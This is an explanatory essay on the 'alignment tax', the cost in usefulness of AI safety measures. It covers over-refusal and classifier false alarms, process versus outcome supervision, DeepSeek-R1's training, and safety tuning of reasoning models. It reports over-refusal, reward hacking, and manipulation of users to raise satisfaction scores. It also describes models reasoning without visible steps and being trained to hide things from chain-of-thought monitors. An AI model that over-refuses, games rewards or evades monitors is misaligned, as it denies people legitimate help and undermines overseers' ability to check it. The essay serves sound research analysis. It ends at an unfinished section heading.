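A preference model only scores responses, and an assistant trained to score well may still become less useful. Bai and colleagues found that their helpful-only assistant was far easier to provoke into harmful responses than the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. But crowdworkers who compared the two on helpfulness alone preferred the helpful-only assistant.

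One comparison instead favored the helpful and harmless model over the helpful-only model. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose good answers to a set of prompts, and crowdworkers compared these with the models' answers. The crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, but the helpful-only model's answers just 51% of the time. If those rates carried over to a direct comparison between the models, the helpful and harmless model would win about 55% of the time. Bai and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the writers' prompts, many of which they considered softball questions. Harmlessness training should reduce helpfulness least on questions like these, since nothing in them looks dangerous.

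Some of the loss in helpfulness came from how Anthropic had collected its data. Many of the project's earlier assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. A model can earn a high harmlessness score just by recognising a risky request and refusing it, while giving a good answer takes much more skill. Training had therefore pushed harmlessness to the top of its range while helpfulness still had plenty of room to improve.

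The crowdworkers made this worse by following instructions to always continue the conversation from the more harmful response. As a result, the data contained few good replies to bad requests, such as replies that explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues called this skill "hostage negotiation". They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, though the final model still declined to say who the most beautiful person is. Better data might have prevented more of the loss of helpfulness, but they expected some of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness to be real and caution to reduce performance at the margin.

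RLHF can therefore have a negative tax as a whole while its harmlessness part has a positive one. Let P be the pretrained model's score on harmless tasks, H the helpful-only model's score, and A the score of the assistant trained on both kinds of data. Then

P − A = (P − H) + (H − A)

In the invented example near the start, the three models completed 40 (P), 74 (H) and 70 (A) tasks. The overall tax, P − A, is −30, which is the sum of −34 for learning to help and +4 for learning to refuse. Bai and colleagues reported an alignment bonus, which means that P − A is negative, but the crowdworkers' preference for the helpful-only assistant suggests that H − A is positive. A developer with no interest in safety would train the model only to help, which in the example would let it complete 4 more tasks.

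The overall figure can also hide a growing loss from harmlessness. Suppose better training raises the helpful-only model to 90 tasks, but stricter refusals limit the final assistant to 80. The overall tax looks better, at −40, although the loss from harmlessness has risen from 4 tasks to 10.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Developers still make helpful-only models. Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), started with one and trained it using written principles. Anthropic also uses helpful-only models to find out how dangerous a new model could be if somebody got round its safety training, and reports the results in the system cards published with its releases. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a helpful-only variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 at running a simulated covert influence campaign, and slightly less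 capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. Such results help assess risk, but they don't show how many ordinary tasks a model fails because of its safety training.

Anthropic also offers the same model with two levels of safeguards, which allows a comparison that Bai and colleagues could not make. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, says they have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers (programs that check exchanges for signs of misuse) block some requests, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted users can access it directly.

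Bai and colleagues had tried an early filter of this sort. It compared the model's internal activity on a new request with its activity on ordinary requests for help, and flagged anything unusual. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the best version ranked the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time, or 94% when given ten harmful examples beforehand. That is impressive for so little data, but a filter this accurate would still stop many harmless requests. Even a much better one would, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones.

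Comparing Fable and Mythos 5.1 shows how much such mistakes reduce performance. The technology blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's results, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. Both use the same weights, so the underlying model had lost no ability, and the classifiers caused the entire 5.1-point alignment tax.

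A false alarm can send a task to another model instead of causing a refusal. According to paddo, a classifier used with the earlier Fable 5 was quietly passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, and users became convinced that Fable itself had got worse. The handover may also reduce safety. In Anthropic's attack tests of the 5.1 release, paddo writes, every successful attack worked against the fallback model.

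False alarms disrupt long tasks more than single questions. If a classifier wrongly stops one harmless step in a thousand, someone asking a single question will hardly ever notice, but a 50-step job has about a 5% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). So a model that very rarely over-refuses single questions can still have a noticeable alignment tax when it carries out long tasks by itself as an agent.

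The difference between Fable and Mythos is not the cost that Bai and colleagues found, because Mythos 5.1 has been through the same harmlessness training as Fable 5.1 and refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. To measure that cost, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos with its helpful-only variant on ordinary work. Outside researchers can make this kind of comparison by testing open reasoning models before and after safety tuning.

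### Over-refusal in 2026

Models now seem to decline few harmless requests, whereas assistants in 2022 recommended therapy to annoyed users. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 rarely over-refused.

Anthropic has shifted more of the caution into the classifiers. Because Fable 5.1 is so good at hacking, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline uses. Fable 5.1's classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Anthropic has also tried to block fewer harmless uses by distinguishing more finely between tasks. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders often need to do. Opus 5's classifiers still block the same search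 in compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

Low over-refusal could mean that models have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or merely that they refuse less of everything. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest some of the second. Anthropic tested it on security tasks without the extra safeguards that customers get, and found that it helped more often than any other model in the comparison with harmless tasks and with dual-use ones, which can serve either attack or defence. It also refused malicious requests least often. If it had only become better at telling requests apart, it would not have refused fewer malicious ones. Bai and colleagues found that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness shrank as preference models grew, but it was still visible on security tasks in a model far more capable than theirs.

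### Whether harmlessness sells

Counting lost tasks leaves out a possible benefit to the developer. A developer might be unable to sell a model that is willing to do anything. If so, a helpful-only model is no real rival, and harmlessness has a market value that could outweigh the lost tasks. Bai and colleagues made a related argument, that they expected aligned models to be more user-friendly and easier to deploy, which left "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". But they were comparing aligned models with pretrained ones, and a helpful-only model is user-friendly too.

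Anthropic's recent releases are better evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model to only a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, because of the risks. It later released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic writes that strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users. Fable and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. So the safeguards don't let Anthropic charge more, but they give it far more potential customers, and losing 5 points on a test matters little by comparison.

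However, the safeguards opened a mass market only because Anthropic had chosen not to sell the model widely without them. A less careful developer could reach the same market with an unfiltered model, unless the law, the threat of lawsuits or fear for its reputation prevented it. There is clearly some demand for fewer restrictions. Anthropic recently expanded its application programmes for organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security work. Leike's example of image generators also suggests such demand, since the less restricted products spread more widely than DALL·E 2.

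The market probably rewards some kinds of harmlessness much more than others. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer its customers will pay for one that doesn't insult them. But the shop gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from using the model to design a pathogen. That filter mostly protects people who aren't paying for it, and the shop may notice it only when it raises a false alarm. Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity classifiers are largely of this kind, so its customers would have little reason to pay for them if given the choice.

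## Process supervision in mathematics: a negative tax that depended on the rival

Customers will pay for sound reasoning, unlike filters against misuse, because a model that reasons badly often gives them wrong answers. Some researchers therefore hoped that supervising a model's reasoning would make it both safer and more capable. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step of its reasoning. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wrote that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". Their evidence came from choosing among finished answers to mathematics and science problems. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model by rewarding its answers rather than its reasoning steps.

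### Why reward the steps?

The safety argument starts with the problem that an outcome reward reinforces whatever produces the outcome. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a 2022 DeepMind study by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, gives the example of an assistant that is rewarded when users report being satisfied. The assistant can earn more reward by helping users better, but also by steering them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each of the assistant's actions by itself, an action earns no extra reward for changing what users later want, so training does not favour it for that effect. This is close to the "myopia" that Hubinger wanted for amplification, where a model ignores the later effects of its answers.

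If a developer keeps outcome rewards and adds a penalty for manipulating people, the penalty only works on manipulation that someone detects. Uesato and colleagues worried that it would remove the obvious cases and leave the subtle ones.

Process supervision also selects for reasoning that people can follow, since somebody has to approve it. The need for human approval is its main drawback. A developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring how much power and space each finished design uses, which takes no understanding of the design. To reward each step, the developer would need experts who could tell a good step from a bad one. Uesato and colleagues concluded that process supervision would be competitive in general only if people got better at understanding such work, perhaps with help from AI.

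### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback by training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the purest outcome version, they showed the model five worked examples and had it attempt each training problem 96 times. They then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, regardless of the reasoning, and repeated the cycle. In the process version, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written step by step.

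At test time, each model again made 96 attempts per problem. The researchers then picked one attempt by majority vote or with a scorer, which is a reward model that judges solutions. An outcome scorer is trained to predict whether the final answer will be right, and a step scorer whether the steps so far are correct. For each model, human raters then checked the reasoning on 200 problems it had answered correctly.

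| What the model learned from | How one attempt was picked | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

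The two kinds of training produced almost the same accuracy on final answers, but the reasoning differed much more. Outcome-based training did not penalise faulty reasoning that led to the right answer. In one example, the outcome-trained model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, 12.

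The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it counted only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7% if it counted mistakes that either rater saw. The 11.4% would be 4.8% or 18.0% by the same two counts. The gap is therefore less certain than the averages suggest, though its direction is the same with and without a scorer.

Better reasoning also had some commercial value, for instance to a tutoring company that would rather have its system decline a problem than get it wrong. When the researchers let the system decline the 30% of problems where its scorer was least confident, errors on the remaining problems fell about fivefold for the model trained on human-written steps, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the scorer's confidence is more accurate when the steps are reliable.

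However, much of the benefit didn't require anyone to label steps. The outcome scorer was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, yet its scores for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sensible step is probably easier for a model than computing the answer internally. When Uesato and colleagues used a scorer's feedback to further train the model that imitated human solutions, the outcome scorer led to 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty reasoning, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the step scorer. On this evidence, the performance tax of process supervision was about zero. Its development tax was positive, because imitating full solutions takes hundreds of tokens of human writing per question, while checking a final answer takes one to four.

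### How Lightman and colleagues scored solutions

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human feedback and a much harder problem set, MATH. They started from the pretrained version of GPT-4, gave it extra training on mathematical text, and had it write solutions one step per line. People then labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. The neutral label covered steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. The final dataset contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

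The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current step scorer. The scorer must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, so a human label was likely to improve the scorer. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as effective.

For each step of a new solution, the trained scorer estimates the probability that the step is correct. The score of the whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

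score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This estimates the probability that every step is correct. For example, one problem from the labelling interface is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The two possible solutions below use invented probabilities.

| Step | Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
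| 1 | The fraction is x/(3x − 7) | 0.98 | The fraction is x/(3x − 7) | 0.98 |
| 2 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.96 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.10 |
| 4 | x = 14 | 0.98 | x = 7 | 0.90 |
| Product | | 0.89 | | 0.09 |

Solution B does not multiply the 7 by 2. Its last step follows correctly from that mistake, and the average of its four probabilities is still fairly high, at 0.74. But the system picks A because it multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging them, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score, which is appropriate in mathematics.

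Multiplying the step probabilities also slightly penalizes long solutions. Five correct steps at 0.97 each give a score of 0.86, and ten give 0.74. Lightman and colleagues tried using the lowest step probability instead, which avoids this penalty, but the results changed little.

### The scores

The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that the step scorer ranked highest had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome scorer did only slightly better than majority voting. The step scorer beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

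On the easiest problems, the outcome scorer's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions increased. With more solutions, there is a greater chance that a wrong one gets a high score. The step scorer's choices stayed reliable on the same solutions, which is slight evidence for both the safety argument and the commercial one.

Some MATH problems were probably in GPT-4's pretraining data, so the researchers also used recent exams that the model couldn't have seen. These were AP exams, which are American tests for secondary school students, and the AMC 10 and 12, which are mathematics competitions. The model wrote 100 solutions to each exam problem.

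| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

By Leike's subtraction, the performance tax of process supervision compared with outcome supervision was 63.8 − 72.9 = −9.1 points across all the exams. Process supervision came out ahead in every comparison, but its margin on individual exams depended heavily on the rival. In calculus, the tax was −17.8 points compared with the outcome scorer but only −6.7 compared with majority voting, which needs no scorer. In the competitions, the outcome scorer was the stronger rival, and process supervision beat it by about 4 points.

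### From better scores to a negative tax

In the main comparison, the two scorers learned from different data. The step scorer learned mostly from wrong solutions chosen to fool it, while the outcome scorer learned from 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger. Each was the researchers' best attempt with that kind of feedback, so this was a fair comparison of the finished scorers, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the labels.

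Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on small models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large step scorer supplied the labels. The researchers trained three kinds of small scorer on identical solutions:

- one learned where the first mistake was, according to the large scorer;
- one learned only whether the large scorer had found any mistake;
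- one learned only whether the final answer was right.

The scorer trained on where the mistakes were did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The scorer trained only on whether the final answer was right did worst, because some of the solutions labeled correct in its training data had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

This is good evidence that locating the mistake helps. For a correct solution, step labels add nothing to the large scorer's overall verdict, so their advantage must come from the wrong solutions. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains a mistake, so a scorer learns very little from another label that only marks the whole solution wrong. The experiment may also explain Uesato and colleagues' near tie. Its trend suggests that a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and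 Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels.

The experiment provides weaker evidence for improved safety than for improved performance. Lightman and colleagues used the same model to write all the solutions and deliberately didn't train it with either scorer's feedback. The system with the step scorer therefore gave better answers, but the safety of the model writing the solutions didn't change. The arguments about manipulation and tampering concern what a model learns when it is rewarded for outcomes, which this experiment didn't test.

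The labels also cost money because people had to provide them, whereas a program can check final answers in MATH for free. The labelers first had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of a set of screening questions. As in the DeepMind study, the performance tax was negative but the development tax was positive, so a developer would have had to decide whether 9 points on an exam were worth collecting hundreds of thousands of human judgements.

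Lightman and colleagues said it was unknown how far the result extended beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues had given a reason to expect differences. In mathematics, a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers already discourages most bad steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. Process supervision should matter most for safety in those cases, but it might also lower the score, because it would stop the model from behaving in ways that raise it.

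### DeepSeek's choice

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described how the company trained a reasoning model with outcome rewards. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, in which a pretrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A fixed rule compared each mathematical answer with the known one, and tests checked each program. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nothing judged the reasoning itself.

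The training compares solutions to the same problem with one another. If r is a solution's reward, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, ignoring the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It treats every step of a solution alike, so a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as the steps that solved the problem. Over many thousands of solutions, such mistakes should mostly become less likely, because they usually lead to wrong answers.

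R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking its most common answer to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek had suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might hold a model back, so it skipped the usual first stage of training, in which a model imitates worked examples.

DeepSeek gave two main reasons for avoiding learned reward models in reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes. In long training runs, the model being trained found ways to get high scores without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the rest of the training process. DeepSeek had tried step-level rewards early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how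 several research projects developed, DeepSeek also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had found the same reward hacking. Models trained with step-level rewards learned to write nonsense or unnecessary steps. This can happen when the rewards are added together. If each acceptable step earns 0.9 points, 5 useful steps earn 4.5 and 20 trivial ones earn 18. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, so extra steps could only lower the result, but they used the product to choose among finished solutions, which can't adapt to exploit the scorer. The 2024 study reduced the problem with two changes to the reward, one of which kept the total bounded. It tested them only on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than R1.

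Process supervision had a negative tax in 2023, when its rival was another learned scorer choosing among answers. DeepSeek later judged that it was not worth the extra computation when the rival was large-scale training against an automatic check. DeepSeek's reasons concern computation and reliability, so we can't infer from them how well R1 would have scored with good step-level rewards. They also apply mainly to tasks with a dependable check. DeepSeek had no such check for tasks such as writing, so it relied on supervised examples and kept reinforcement learning short. In formal mathematics, where a program verifies every line of a proof, the choice between rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes largely disappears, because only a proof with valid steps earns the reward.

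### What o1 did not prove

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company's public documents on o1 described reinforcement learning that improved the model's reasoning, but did not say that OpenAI had rewarded individual steps. Some people still took o1's success as proof that process supervision had paid off, a natural guess because OpenAI had published Lightman and colleagues' study the year before.

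Later statements haven't confirmed the guess. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), traced the company's confidence in reasoning models to RLSlow, a mid-2023 project, and described the advance as letting pretrained models "form their own chains of thought". That sounds more like R1-Zero than like training on steps people had approved, though it doesn't establish how OpenAI gave rewards. Until OpenAI says more, o1 is not evidence for or against a negative tax on process supervision.

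### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward made the model perform slightly worse. In a test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

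This is a small but clear alignment tax, measured by comparing results with and without one reward. The difference between R1-Zero and R1 is much harder to interpret. R1 followed instructions far better, scoring 83.3% on one test against R1-Zero's 46.6%, and did slightly better on AIME. It did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on a set of hard science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). But DeepSeek had also added hundreds of thousands of training examples and a second round of reinforcement learning, which included training to avoid harmful responses, so readability may have had little to do with the lower scores.

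*Think Natively* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter model meant to reason in the user's own language. Without a reward for using the right language, the model was more accurate, but it answered every question in English. The model was also trained with a second reward, which used its own English answers as a reference. Removing this reward lowered the model's score on a combined measure of accuracy and using the right language. So even within one model, the effect of rewarding the reasoning depended on which reward was used.

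In 2022, Uesato and colleagues wanted people to understand a model's reasoning steps so that they could reward good ones. Developers now also use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, to catch misbehaviour. They typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this monitoring a promising but imperfect safeguard, warned that it might be fragile, and asked leading developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

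This kind of monitor only works if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written steps needn't match what happens inside the network. This matters more as models learn to do harder work without writing anything. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

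Ordinary progress in capability seems to be much of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. OpenAI's researchers called their measures imperfect, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that models which predict text better can reliably do more without writing out their reasoning. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that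 oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

If this is right, keeping reasoning readable could reduce performance by much more than DeepSeek's small loss in coding. A developer that wanted its models to keep depending on written reasoning might have to give up some improvements in pretraining or architecture, which are among the main ways to make a model more capable. Nobody has published an estimate of this tax, and it would be largest when measured against the strongest rival, who would accept every improvement.

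Rewarding reasoning that looks good to a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor is looking for. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used this kind of training as one of three ways to make models harder to monitor, so that they could test a remedy. The remedy is an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It needs no human labels and no monitor, so it doesn't penalise the model for revealing something bad. It made all three models easier to monitor, and in models that hadn't been made harder to monitor, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. An extra training stage is a development tax, which a developer could more easily accept than a weaker model, as long as the training doesn't also lower the model's scores.

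## Safety tuning of reasoning models: a measured cost, and attempts to remove it

Teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can greatly lower its reasoning scores. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained three open reasoning models on refusals and tested them before and after. Across three reasoning tests, their main model lost an average of 7 points with one set of refusals and 31 points with another. They named this loss the safety tax. In Leike's terms it is a performance tax, and it comes from safety training alone, because they compared the same model on the same tests.

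### A thousand refusals

Developers made all three 32-billion-parameter models by further training the same instruction-tuned Qwen model on worked reasoning. This made them better at mathematics and science but less safe. When Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 harmful questions, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them, and s1.1-32B, the study's main model, to 60.4%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, likewise found that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's output) may weaken safety.

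Huang and colleagues then gave each model five passes of supervised training on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each example contains long reasoning about the particular request before the refusal.

| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA (hard science questions) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
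|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight processors nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also undid all the gains from reasoning training and left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but it was also much less effective at reducing harmful answers. When asked for the "f word" in Spanish, the original s1.1 reasoned for more than 700 words and found it. After SafeChain training, it still tried to help but concluded that no such word existed.

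Huang and colleagues measured reasoning in the other two models with GPQA only. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled model by 1 point and LIMO's by 8, and it didn't make LIMO safer, since LIMO's share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The experiment doesn't establish why the short refusals did more damage. One likely reason is that DirectRefusal teaches a model to stop thinking after one sentence as well as to refuse. None of its examples shows a question that deserves longer thought, so the habit could spread to mathematics, where accuracy depends on long working. Huang and colleagues could have tested this by reporting how long the tuned models reasoned about mathematics problems, but they didn't. They conjecture that text resembling a model's own output may damage it less, since a larger DeepSeek model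 wrote SafeChain's reasoning and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost the least from it. Length can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another group that got a better trade-off from *shorter* safety reasoning.

### Projecting the safety update

The usual explanation for such losses is interference, since a network keeps all its abilities in the same parameters. Each training step computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change with each parameter, and uses it to adjust the parameters so that the error falls. A gradient computed only from refusals contains no information about mathematics, so following it can overwrite parameters the model uses for mathematics. Sun and colleagues treat this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses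 an old skill while learning a new one. They call it one cause among several, along with poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals.

One remedy is to keep rehearsing the old skills, as OpenAI did when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training. Sun and colleagues change the safety gradient instead. Their method, OGPSA, first computes gradients on small samples of general tasks, such as 100–200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness. It converts these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, called u₁, u₂ and so on. From every safety gradient g, it then subtracts the part that lies along those directions:

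g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …

Training uses g̃ in place of g, and the method recomputes the general directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

Take a model with just two parameters. Suppose the gradient of its general loss is u = (0.6, 0.8) and its safety gradient is g = (2, −4). The overlap is g·u = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 4 = −2, so

g̃ = (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

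With a step size of 0.1, the two kinds of training would have these effects:

| Training | Change in parameters | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (−0.20, 0.40) | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Projected | (−0.32, 0.24) | −1.6 | 0 |

The projected step keeps 80% of the safety improvement without reducing performance on the general tasks. However, this calculation treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for small steps. The projection also protects only the abilities that the developer sampled. When Sun and colleagues used a helpfulness direction alone, the model kept much less of its factual accuracy than with a truthfulness direction.

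Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the same geometry to a model's internal activity. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. If K contains the layer's inputs on general tasks and safety training changes the weights by Δ, the layer's new outputs are

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

These equal the old outputs whenever ΔK = 0. The method, NSPO, collects K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, finds the directions in which those inputs have almost no component, and restricts safety training to changing the weights along those directions. In the two-parameter example, if (0.6, 0.8) were a general input to the layer, the change (−0.32, 0.24) would leave the output unchanged, because 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.

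Projection works well only if enough directions are unused. When Niu and colleagues built K from 2,000 examples instead of 500, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe.

### Scores with and without projection

The scores below are Sun and colleagues' results for supervised safety training followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses, with and without OGPSA. Higher is better on every test.

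| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Ordinary | Projected | Llama3.1-8B: before | Ordinary | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
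| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions. For Llama, it recovered 60% and lost some of the safety. The paper's headline figure, the average percentage change over ten tests, makes projection look better than this. Projection raised that average from 34% to 43% on Qwen, but SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 of those 9 points, because a rise from 0.5% to 3.0% of questions is very large in relative terms. Sun and colleagues do advise readers to look at the separate scores.

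NSPO did better in its own paper's tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while the MATH score went from 74.8% to 75.1%. Another safety method also reached 0.5% but lowered the MATH score to 37.2%. On Llama3-8B, most general scores stayed within about a point of their original values, but the win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

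The extra computation is modest. In supervised training, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training and just over 4 hours for mixing in general data. NSPO added about 8% to each training step on Qwen. Projection therefore removes most of the performance tax but adds a small development tax, at least in models of this size. Neither method's main tests used reasoning models.

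### SAVeR² and the return of over-refusal

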